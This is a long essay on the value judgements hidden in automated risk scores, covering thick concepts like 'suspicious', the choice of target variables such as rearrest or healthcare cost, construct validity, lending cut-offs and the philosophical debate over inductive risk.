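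The software does support one descriptive output: "most guards at this site would call this man suspicious". Anyone can check this prediction by asking the guards, but their answers won't show whether they are right about him. If the guards are prejudiced against black men, the prediction will be accurate but grossly unfair to those men. A developer who shortens the output to "suspicious" replaces a prediction about the guards with a judgement of the man.

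### When the people who label disagree

Guards who share a language will still sometimes disagree with each other. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays on thick concepts discusses the word "selfish". Some people hold that morality requires impartiality, and others that we may favour those close to us. The two groups can mean the same thing by "selfish" and still disagree about who is selfish, because they disagree about values. A separationist can accept this by saying that the word has a loose descriptive core and that people use their values to settle the rest, which would also explain why McDowell's list is so untidy.

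Anyone building a classifier therefore has to choose whose values settle the rest. Suppose ten guards each label the same 1,000 clips. They agree unanimously on 700 and split six to four on the other 300. The developer settles each split by majority vote, so disputed clips look the same in the data as unanimous ones. Software that reproduces every majority label will score 100%, although it contradicts 1,200 of the guards' 10,000 judgements, or 12%.

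The average may hide a consistent split among the guards. If the same four are in the minority every time, the software's ratings differ from each of theirs on 30% of the clips and always match those of the other six. The score would not show whether those four are careless or are the only ones who know the neighbourhood.

People disagree about descriptive labels too. Two people who disagree about whether a bag in a dark picture is black or navy can check the bag itself. If two guards have watched the same clip, know the same facts and still disagree about "suspicious", it is much less clear what else they could check. Instead of settling the disagreement by vote, the developer could have the software predict that six guards in ten would use the word. That would be more honest, but someone would still have to choose the guards.

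### Anaemia and other conditions

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defended a sharp distinction between description and evaluation without needing a theory of attitudes. His opponents claimed that nobody can describe human affairs without evaluating them, and one had written that a strictly factual account of a concentration camp, with no mention of cruelty, would be "a bitter satire". In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, Nagel (1961) replied that they had confused two senses of "value judgement".

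Nagel gives the example of an investigator who decides that an animal is anaemic. She judges how far it meets a standard, in this case having fewer red blood cells than normal, and Nagel calls this a characterizing judgement. If she adds that anaemia is a bad state because it leaves the animal less able to maintain itself, she makes an appraising judgement. She can characterize the animal as anaemic without appraising its condition, but she can't sensibly regret that it is anaemic unless she can first establish, independently of her regret, that it is.

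Nagel acknowledged that ordinary language mixes description with evaluation. He granted that sociologists who call people "mercenary", "cruel" or "deceitful" are often disapproving of them as well as describing them. He added that physicists do the same when they call a pump inefficient or a clock inaccurate. He thought separating description from evaluation was often tedious but never impossible in principle.

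The distinction between characterizing and appraising judgements works well where somebody has fixed a standard in advance. The normal number of red cells is a little vague, since it varies with age and altitude, but a laboratory can count the cells. Likewise, if a bank defines "creditworthy" as a probability of default below 10%, its software makes only the characterizing judgement, and its directors make the appraising one.

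"Suspicious" is harder to make purely factual. Nagel allows that a sociologist might call a community's attitude to its gods mercenary on a "total impression", without being able to state her exact grounds, and he still counts this as primarily a characterizing judgement. McDowell's followers would dispute that. If she cannot say what the impression rests on, she can't show that her disapproval played no part in it. The same doubt applies to a guard's hunch that a man in a doorway is suspicious.

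Nagel spoke of the "pejorative overtone" of words like "cruel", and Väyrynen has since argued for a fairly similar view. As Kirchin reports it, such words convey praise or blame through context, tone of voice and similar factors, and the evaluation is not part of their meaning. Kirchin rejects this because he thinks being for or against things is part of these concepts. But if Väyrynen is right, "dangerous" could be factual in meaning and still have all the effects that worry Robbins.

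A ban on evaluative words would then allow some value judgements and could block labels that express almost none. "Missed two payments" contains no evaluative word, but it would convey a criticism if a bank printed it in red under the heading "concerns". "Dangerous" on a drum of solvent might be little more than a handling instruction. Robbins's rule can avoid this problem if it covers whatever an output implies in the context where people will read it. The people who apply the rule would then have to check headings and colours as well as vocabulary, and they could not approve a word for every use.

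### Whether "risk" is a thick term

People use "risk" for the chance of something unwanted, so they don't speak of the risk that a borrower will repay, even when the probability is 86%. This suggests that the word evaluates as well as describes. Möller (2009), in *Thick Concepts in Practice*, classes both risk and safety as thick concepts, which do both. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research that it funds, states that neither can be reduced to descriptive concepts alone. Many risk analysts instead treat risk as an objective property of the world.

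For a score that predicts a single outcome, the analysts seem to have the stronger argument. A bank can replace "14% risk of default" with "14% probability of default" and lose only the suggestion that default is unwelcome, which the lender already knew. Whether an outcome is unwelcome depends on whose side you take. Lenders also talk of prepayment risk, the chance that a borrower will pay off a loan early and so cost them interest, but most borrowers would be glad to be able to repay early.

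The evaluation is harder to remove when someone compares different harms. Suppose one loan carries a 10% chance of losing £1,000 and another a 2% chance of losing £5,000. The expected loss is £100 in both cases, so the risks are equal on that measure. A small lender that would go bankrupt if it lost £5,000 will reasonably call the second loan riskier. No further fact about the probabilities will prove the lender wrong, because "riskier" here depends on how bad each loss would be.

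The same difficulty is worse with "dangerous". Suppose one defendant has a moderate chance of punching someone in a bar, and another has a small chance of killing someone. A machine can estimate both chances, but it can't rank the defendants by dangerousness until somebody decides how many punches are as bad as a death.

### Three attempts at a rewrite

"Suspicious" loses the most meaning when it is replaced with a factual description. Robbins's substitute, "loitering", already hints that the man has no business being there. A stricter version would be "stood alone within five metres of the entrance for 22 minutes". This is easy to check, but it no longer distinguishes a burglar from somebody waiting for a friend. It also omits whatever else the guard would have noticed, such as the man turning his face away from the camera. The designer could add that detail, and then the next, but the list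 would again be endless. Her choice of measurements is also evaluative, since she would hardly have picked 22 minutes by the door unless she thought that people who stand there that long tend to have bad intentions.

"Creditworthy" is easier to restate as fact than "dangerous". The replacement might be "86% of borrowers with similar files repaid on time". This drops the suggestion that a lender ought to trust the person with money, but it also loses some description. A credit officer who knew her customers may have used the word for people who would sell their car before missing a payment, and a percentage for similar files does not single them out. The percentage is easier to measure, and for most loans the substitution is probably acceptable, but the bank should not assume that it captures what the officer meant by "creditworthy".

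The third label, "likely fraud", combines a vague word with a thick one. "Likely" is easy to make precise, because the software can print the probability, which shows the reader whether the label means 20% or 80%. "Fraud" means that someone deceived others on purpose and was wrong to do so. For a benefits claim, the software could print only the discrepancy, such as "reported income £900 a month, tax record £1,400", which a clerk can quickly verify. But the same discrepancy could result from a lie or from misreading the form, and the label was meant to distinguish between the two.

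The designer might then try to restore the likelihood by stating that "investigators classed 20% of claims with a gap this size as fraud". This is descriptive, since anyone with the files can count, but it brings back the thick word "fraud" as the investigators' judgement of earlier claimants. Those investigators can at least be identified, and a claimant who objects to the 20% can ask how they told a lie from a mistake.

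## Choosing what a score predicts

When a benefits office reports how many similar claims its investigators classed as fraud, it is predicting its investigators' verdicts, because it has no record of who meant to deceive. Most risk scores involve a similar substitution. Courts want to keep the public safe, lenders want to make sound loans and hospitals want to help the patients who need it most, but nobody can train a learning algorithm on an aim, so somebody has to pick a target variable to stand in for it.

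*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, illustrates the choice of target with college admissions. An admissions committee traditionally argues about how much weight to give to achievement, character and special circumstances. A college that uses prediction instead picks a target, such as the grades an applicant would get if admitted, and derives the weights from past students' data, so the argument is mostly about the target. Grades are a poor summary of what colleges look for, and a college that ranked applicants by predicted grades would favour people who take easy classes.

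Having to name a target also has an advantage. The chapter describes research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. An authority that used a predictive model would have had to state what it was trying to achieve. But in practice, organisations usually choose what the chapter calls a "target of convenience", one for which they already have data.

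### Reoffending, rearrest and reconviction

A court assessing whether a defendant will endanger the public would ideally predict reoffending, but no court has a record of every crime, so rearrest is usually used instead. Rearrest misses crimes that police never detect and includes arrests of innocent people. Reconviction excludes many mistaken arrests, but it also misses guilty people whose cases prosecutors drop. Rearrest for a violent offence is closer to what most people fear, but it is rarer, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

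The developer also has to choose how far ahead the score predicts. One year may suit a decision about release before trial, while a parole board might care about five. But a five-year score has to be trained on people released at least five years ago, when policing and the law may have been different.

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice can matter. The first man shoplifts, the second has a conviction for a serious assault, and the third defrauds people from his home.

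| Outcome | Shoplifter | Man convicted of assault | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New offence within two years | 60% | 25% | 80% |
| Rearrest within one year | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Rearrest within two years | 55% | 20% | 15% |
| Rearrest within five years | 65% | 35% | 70% |
| Reconviction within two years | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| Rearrest for violence within two years | 3% | 15% | 1% |

The fraudster is the most likely to commit another crime, but fraud investigations are slow, so his chance of rearrest exceeds the shoplifter's only after several years. The man convicted of assault ranks highest for violence, and also for reconviction, because in this example prosecutors drop most shoplifting cases. If a court detained only the riskiest of the three, its choice would depend on which row of the table it used. Every figure could be correct, and more data would not settle which row the court should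 use, because that depends on how much it cares about stolen goods, lost savings and injuries.

A single target can also combine very different events. The documentation for COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe developed for American courts, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years" (quoted in Jacobs and Wallach, *Measurement and Fairness*, 2019). An arrest for a petty offence therefore counts as much as an arrest for murder. COMPAS also has a pretrial release scale, which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, describe as the likelihood that a defendant will miss court or have a new felony arrest. On that scale, a defendant who misses a hearing has the same outcome as one arrested for armed robbery.

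### What policing does to the record

Rearrest depends on the police as well as on the person arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research by Beckett and colleagues on drug deliveries in Seattle. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did.

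Where some neighbourhoods are policed more heavily than others, a model trained on rearrest can rank people in the wrong order of risk, which is worse than somewhat overstating the risk of everyone in the heavily policed areas. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be caught if they do, so the model can give them the higher risk score.

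Suppose two men each have three past arrests. Police make an arrest for one offence in five where the first man lives, and for one in twenty where the second lives. Past arrests are partly luck, so a sensible forecast puts both men closer to the average than their records alone would suggest. Suppose the forecast for the next two years is six offences by the first man and twelve by the second. The first man's chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, and the second man's is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A score that predicts arrest would therefore be much higher for the first man, although he is expected to commit half as many offences.

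Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They had data on real rearrests but had to simulate the offences, since nobody knows the true number. They compared a model that used only age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. In their theory, location always helps to predict rearrest, but whether it helped to predict offending depended on the assumption behind the simulation. Adding location made predictions of offending worse when they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. Nobody can tell from arrest records whether that assumption is true, so a developer who checks a model only against rearrests could make it worse at predicting offending without noticing.

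Even if a police force had a perfect record of crime, predicting crime might not be the right goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that predicting crimes is different from preventing them. Police who patrol wherever a model predicts crime may simply observe more of it and make more arrests. To reduce crime, they need to know what effect a patrol would have, which generally takes an experiment.

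### Ninety days overdue

Lenders have better records than courts, because they know whether a payment arrived. They usually define default as being a set number of days overdue within a fixed period, such as 90 days within two years. A bank can apply this definition to thousands of old files without asking anyone's opinion.

Defining default by how late a payment is within a two-year period produces some odd classifications. A borrower who pays every instalment 40 days late never defaults, but one who misses payments during four months in hospital counts as a defaulter even after repaying everything with interest. Someone who stops paying for good in the third year counts as a success. A bank could use a shorter limit, such as 30 days, which would give it more defaults to learn from but would include people who had merely forgotten to pay. It could also predict its actual losses, though it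 may not know those for years, until debt collectors have finished. If it predicted profit, a customer who repaid early might look worse than one who paid late fees for years.

All of these targets leave out what the loan does to the borrower. A woman might borrow £1,000 at a high interest rate to repair the car she drives to work. She might keep up the payments by skipping meals and falling behind on her rent, and finally sell the car to pay the last instalment. The lender's files would record a loan repaid on time, and a model trained on them would learn to approve people like her.

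A lender could try to measure hardship by asking borrowers a year later how they are managing, or by checking whether their other debts have grown. This would cost money, and a lender that has been repaid has little reason to ask. Predicting default therefore means counting the lender's losses and ignoring most of the borrower's. That may be a reasonable choice for a business, but a regulator or a debt charity might well choose differently even if they agreed with the lender about the facts.

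### When a hospital predicted cost instead of need

The clearest measured case of a score whose target did not match its purpose comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

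The health systems wanted to know which patients would benefit most from the extra help. That is hard to estimate, so they assumed it would be the patients with the greatest needs. The software's developers used medical spending to stand in for need. Their model took in a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, and predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year.

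Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers also had medical records and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with the patient's later health and costs.

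The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

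Both findings can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated, on average, $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost correctly was bound to understate the needs of Black patients.

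To find out how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, which treats mild and severe conditions alike. But the laboratory results make it unlikely that this way of measuring need explains the whole gap.

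They then trained three new models in the same way on different targets: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The models were similarly good at predicting one another's targets, but they selected different people. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

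Doctors corrected little, if any, of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

These results do not show how the product works today. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* later used the case as its example of label bias, the training of a model on a biased substitute for the outcome that matters.

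Later work has tried to detect or reduce the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the AEquity tool could identify the least biased of the three targets from a sample of only 1,024 patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data to test a remedy for developers who have to use cost as the target. They removed past spending and demographic details from the inputs, leaving only current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

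Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reviewed seven prominent healthcare algorithms, with bias in the target variable among their concerns. They found that some popular ways of making such algorithms fairer can leave patients of every racial and ethnic group worse off. They recommend judging a design by its results for patients, which again requires somebody to decide which results count.

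### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Social scientists had methods for finding such mismatches long before machine learning. They use the word "construct" for something that researchers cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, and have to infer from what they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers of risk scores should check construct validity, because they tend to treat the recorded outcome as the thing they care about.

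Even a measure as simple as monthly income can be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach describe a fault that Human Rights Watch reported in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The software added up the wages a person received within a month of their claim date. Someone paid a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, even though each payment was recorded correctly.

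Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Face validity is only a first check that the numbers look plausible, and they expect COMPAS would pass it. Content validity is more demanding because the measure has to cover the whole construct and nothing else. Arrests fall short of this standard as a measure of crime, since some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests are false. Medical costs also fall short as a measure of need because they partly reflect access to care.

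A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. This agreement can mislead, because COMPAS would probably agree with any other score that relied on arrests. Discriminant validity concerns whether a measure has picked up something it should not. Black Americans' health is much worse on average, so one would expect Black patients to make up a large share of those selected by a measure of need. They made up 18% of the patients the hospital's software selected, which was a warning sign.

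Predictive validity, in this sense, is how well a measure predicts related facts that it does not already include. Predicted cost did badly here because the same predicted cost corresponded to different states of health in Black and White patients. Hypothesis validity similarly concerns whether the measure supports what researchers have reason to believe about the construct, for example that people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health.

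The last aspect, consequential validity, covers what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach think we should not use a measure where its consequences would compromise values we want to uphold. This is good advice, but it probably does not belong under validity. A thermometer does not become less accurate because someone uses it in a cruel experiment. If validity includes consequences, it depends partly on values, and nobody could establish that a score is valid by checking records alone. The other six aspects are enough to show that cost was a poor measure of need.

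*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* disagrees that ordinary checks would have caught the problem. It argues that a conventional evaluation would have found cost to be a reliable measure of how much care patients use, and would have approved the model. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because cost measures use well but need badly, and the result of the check depends on which one the evaluator wants to measure. Jacobs and Wallach assume that the evaluator starts from need. If the hospital never clearly stated that need was the aim, a validity check could not establish that it was.

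### Values in the question, facts in the answer

A defender of factual scores can accept all of this and still argue that values determine which question a developer asks, but not the answer. If a bank's directors choose 90 days because they care about profit, a debt charity that dislikes the target can still count the same files and find that the same 14% of borrowers fell 90 days behind. Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising judgements supports this defence.

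This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it helps to locate some disagreements. The hospital software answered its question about cost accurately. Critics objected that cost was the wrong question, and improving the accuracy of the prediction would not have met their objection. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* adds that the health system may have wanted to reduce costs all along, whoever's health benefited. In that case there was no mismatch between target and aim, and the objection is to the aim itself. (Obermeyer and colleagues also accept that saving money was at least part of the programme's purpose, and they call the choice of cost reasonable on those grounds.)

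The reply is weaker when the target is someone's opinion, such as the guards' judgements of which film clips were "suspicious". If software grades essays by predicting the marks teachers would give, the teachers' values shape both the target and the software's grades.

Readers may not know whether a risk score predicts arrest or reoffending. Northpointe's documentation defined recidivism as a new arrest, but Jacobs and Wallach found that it also described the company's method as an objective way of "estimating the likelihood of reoffending". Even Rubel and colleagues, who are careful writers, explain the general recidivism scale as the risk that a defendant "will have subsequent, new offenses". A busy judge will probably read the score that way too.

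For the two men with three arrests each, the figures of 74% and 46% are correct as chances of rearrest. But a judge who takes them as a measure of future crime will think the first man is the greater threat, although he is expected to commit half as many offences. She may weigh liberty against safety carefully and still detain the wrong man. Robbins's rule against evaluative outputs would not prevent this, because the figures are purely descriptive. They mislead her because they describe rearrest, and she needs to know about future crime.

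Printing the target next to the number, as in "74% of people with similar records were arrested again within two years", makes a misleading statement true. A judge who reads it can then ask how heavily the police patrol the defendant's neighbourhood. But if she cares about violence and has only a probability of any arrest, she must either rely on that figure or do without one, and many judges will find it hard to ignore the only number in the file.

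Printing the target beside a score helps even less when the software selects people before anyone reads their scores. At the hospital, a patient could fall below the 97th percentile for predicted cost but above it for predicted chronic conditions. The developers' choice of target, made years earlier and without knowing anything about the patient, then determined whether the hospital automatically selected that patient.

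## The cost of errors and the cut-off in lending

If value judgements determine only what a score predicts, someone still has to decide how to act on the prediction. This decision is simplest in lending, where a bank can estimate roughly what it earns when a borrower repays and what it loses when she defaults. The bank can then use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to calculate a cut-off from those two amounts. On this view, the software's task of estimating a probability is entirely separate from people's task of supplying the costs.

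### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a lender gains an amount g if a borrower repays and loses an amount L if she defaults, while refusing her earns nothing and costs nothing. If her probability of default is p, the average result of lending to many people like her is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

The lender should lend when this is above zero, which happens when

p < g ÷ (g + L)

The odds of repayment have to be better than L to g. A lender that could lose nine times as much as it could gain needs odds better than 9 to 1.

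The imaginary bank's scale, on which every 20 points double the odds, can be written with natural logarithms as

score = 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds of repayment)

Here 487.1 is the score of somebody who is as likely to default as to repay, and 28.85 is 20 divided by ln 2. The bank and the figures below are invented.

Suppose a bank gains £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £9,000 on a default. The highest default risk it can accept without expecting a loss is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%, which corresponds to a score of about 550. An applicant who scored 540 has a 14% chance of default. The bank refuses her because it would lose about £400 on the average loan to someone like her. A public guarantee scheme then offers to cover £5,000 of every loss. The bank's loss on a default falls to £4,000, its limit rises to 20%, or a score of about 527, and the average loan to someone like her now earns about £300.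 The bank accepts her, though no fact about her has changed.

This is good evidence that a verdict of "decline" involves more than the 14% probability. It also gives a lender a reason to share the probability without the verdict, because another lender with different costs can use the probability but would be misled by the verdict.

The value judgement in the cut-off is less obvious. The bank's accountants can look up g and L, and if the bank cares only about profit, the rest is arithmetic. The value judgement is that only the bank's money counts. In the example, taxpayers bear £5,000 of each loss through the guarantee scheme, and the formula omits their share.

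It leaves the borrower out too. Let b be what the loan is worth to a borrower who repays it, and h the harm that default does to a borrower, both in pounds. If refusing her leaves her no better or worse off, the limit becomes

p < (g + b) ÷ (g + b + L + h)

With the guarantee in place, someone who set both b and h at £2,000 would lend up to a 33% chance of default, while someone who set b at £500 and h at £8,500 would stop at about 11%, refusing riskier applicants to protect them from harm. Neither could find b or h in the bank's accounts. The view that borrowers should weigh the harm to themselves, which is fairly common among lenders, is also a value judgement.

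Even a lender that cares only about profit can get the costs wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out when a table of costs is reasonable and warns against economically incoherent ones. One easy mistake is to enter £1,000 as the gain from a good borrower and again as the cost of refusing her. The bank then acts as if the gain, g, were £2,000. With the original loss of £9,000, this double counting raises its limit on default risk from 10% to 18%, so it accepts the applicant.

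### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) base a general model of decisions on this division of labour. They define judgement as working out what each action would be worth in each possible situation.

Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank is certain whether the payment is legitimate or fraudulent, it only needs to know which response is better. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or pay a thief. The same holds for loans. If software could sort every applicant into a group with a 1% chance of default or a group with a 95% chance, limits of 10% and 20% would produce identical decisions. The costs decide the case of the applicant with a 14% chance of default only because that figure lies between the two limits, and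 real credit scores put a great many people in the middle.

A probability alone is not enough to make a decision. In one radiology example, a program might report that the mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide on a biopsy, a doctor also needs to know how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to cut into a healthy patient. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist is the right person to make that judgement. Banks face the same question, since the data scientist, the credit director and the regulator could each claim responsibility for it.

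So far this supports Robbins, because in the model machines predict and people judge. But the model rests on an unproven assumption that judgement needs human understanding. The reason given was that, in 2019, an AI could work out what people value only in rudimentary experiments in closed settings. A machine could also be trained to predict what a particular credit director would say a default costs. That would be a prediction of her judgement, much as "most guards would call this man suspicious" is a prediction about guards.

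Agrawal and colleagues also hold that people can encode judgement in a machine, and that automation works this way. On their account, a driverless car is possible because somebody can say what it should do in each situation it recognises. A bank that writes "refuse anyone above 10%" has made one judgement and applied it to every applicant. Their model implies that a machine can also handle cases where nobody can predict well enough to improve on a standard response. An applicant with an unusual history may therefore be refused automatically, while staff review cases that are uncommon but still predictable enough to assess individually.

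People may also delegate too much. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) conclude that humans will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

A cut-off can also determine who gets to judge. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates four activities, which are predicting, evaluating a case against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising action on them. TypeSafe AI, the company that sells the Jev model for cheap automated decisions, suggests using thresholds to determine when software acts alone and when it passes a case to a person. Hill observes that such thresholds can change who decides in practice. Suppose a bank automatically accepts everyone above 550, refuses everyone below 527 and sends the rest to a loan officer. If a manager raises the lower line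 to 545, the officer keeps the same authority but uses it on fewer applicants, because someone who scores 540 is now refused automatically.

### Accepting a claim or reporting its probability

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert can report a probability and leave the value judgements to someone else. They call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older.

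Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain, he argued, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner set aside weaker arguments for his conclusion, including the argument that scientists choose their problems according to what they care about. His opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science starts, just as a defender of factual scores says that the choice of target variable comes before the scoring.

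If he is right, a credit analyst who calls someone "creditworthy" is making a value judgement, even if she thinks she is only reporting a finding. The obvious way to avoid this is to report only the probability.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave a good reason for scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. In his example, a physician wants to give children a polio vaccine from a batch that is probably free of live virus, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch once and for all will fail one of them. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The scientist should give both of them the probability and let each weigh the harm a mistake would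 do.

Jeffrey's rule for weighing the consequences of an error is the same as the lender's. A skater thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold, which puts the chance of a soaking at 20%. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the highest risk she should accept is 50%, so she should try the ice. If the soaking is ten times as bad as the skating is good, that limit falls to 9%, and she should stay on the bank.

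Credit agencies seem well suited to this arrangement because one agency serves many lenders, as Jeffrey's scientist serves both the physician and the veterinarian. A lender that loses £9,000 on a default and another that loses £4,000 can both use a 14% estimate of default risk, but the label "creditworthy" would be wrong for one of them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating that the probability is 14% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 14%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and that the view might not survive its difficulties. Another was that physics textbooks present laws without probabilities.

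The lending case suggests that each of them was partly right. Suppose the 14% comes from 200 earlier borrowers, 28 of whom defaulted. By the usual statistical convention, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 19%, so the applicant's risk might be above or below a 10% limit. A bank that wants only the highest average profit can ignore this uncertainty. Its expected profit is linear in p, so it needs only its best single estimate and doesn't have to accept anything as true, which supports Jeffrey. But somebody had to decide that 200 borrowers were enough and that the model was ready to use, and a sensible person would take more care over those decisions if mistakes would ruin people.

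The philosopher Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics had good objections to Rudner's argument but thinks it can be repaired for scientists who advise policymakers. The repair relies partly on the difference between private and public decisions. An analyst may privately lean towards 14% without having decided anything, but sending that figure to forty lenders is an action, and she can take it too early.

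The same difficulty arises for whole models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which researchers tried to predict how people's lives would turn out, mostly with poor results. If someone wrongly concludes that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up useful tools. If someone wrongly concludes that they are easy to predict, governments may spend money on tools that fail the people they were meant to help. Reporting a probability for each person doesn't avoid either risk, because someone has to accept or reject the model first.

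### Values in the evidence

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, answers Jeffrey differently. She argues that scientists risk error long before they have a result to report, and that whoever receives the result cannot see those risks or judge for themselves how serious the errors would be.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that Dow Chemical published in 1978. Toxicologists fed it to rats for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. American regulators relied heavily on the results. A pathologist re-examined the slides of the female rats for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each examination produced a different count of tumours from the same slides. The seven pathologists disagreed about some slides and settled those by majority vote.

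A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide healthy will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which risks people's health. Calling every doubtful slide cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous than it may be and risks needless costs to industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but it could not here because the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other signs of poisoning. After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its rules. A legislator who received only the final tumour rates could not have undone the pathologists' choices.

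Loan files contain doubtful cases too. A borrower may have withheld a payment because of a dispute with the bank, or a clerk may have agreed to a new repayment schedule just before the old one lapsed. Suppose that among 1,000 past borrowers with similar files, 90 clearly defaulted and 40 are doubtful. Counting the doubtful ones as repaid gives a default rate of 9%, and counting them as defaults gives 13%. If the bank's limit is 10%, the person who codes those 40 files determines whether the next similar applicant gets a loan.

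Software can do this sort of coding without anyone noticing. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), a paper on medicine, recommends safeguards against labels that "silently become recorded facts" when a system first classifies a patient and then estimates a risk. A lending system might read an applicant's bank statements and estimate a 60% chance that she has a steady job. If 5% of people with steady jobs default and 30% of the others do, her chance of default is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. If the system records only the more likely label, "steady job", it will report 5% instead.

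Douglas accepts an indirect role for values, in which the consequences of a mistake affect how much evidence someone demands, but rejects a direct role in deciding what is true. For example, a coder may reasonably take extra care over doubtful files because errors could shut people out of credit, but she may not record a default because she dislikes the borrower.

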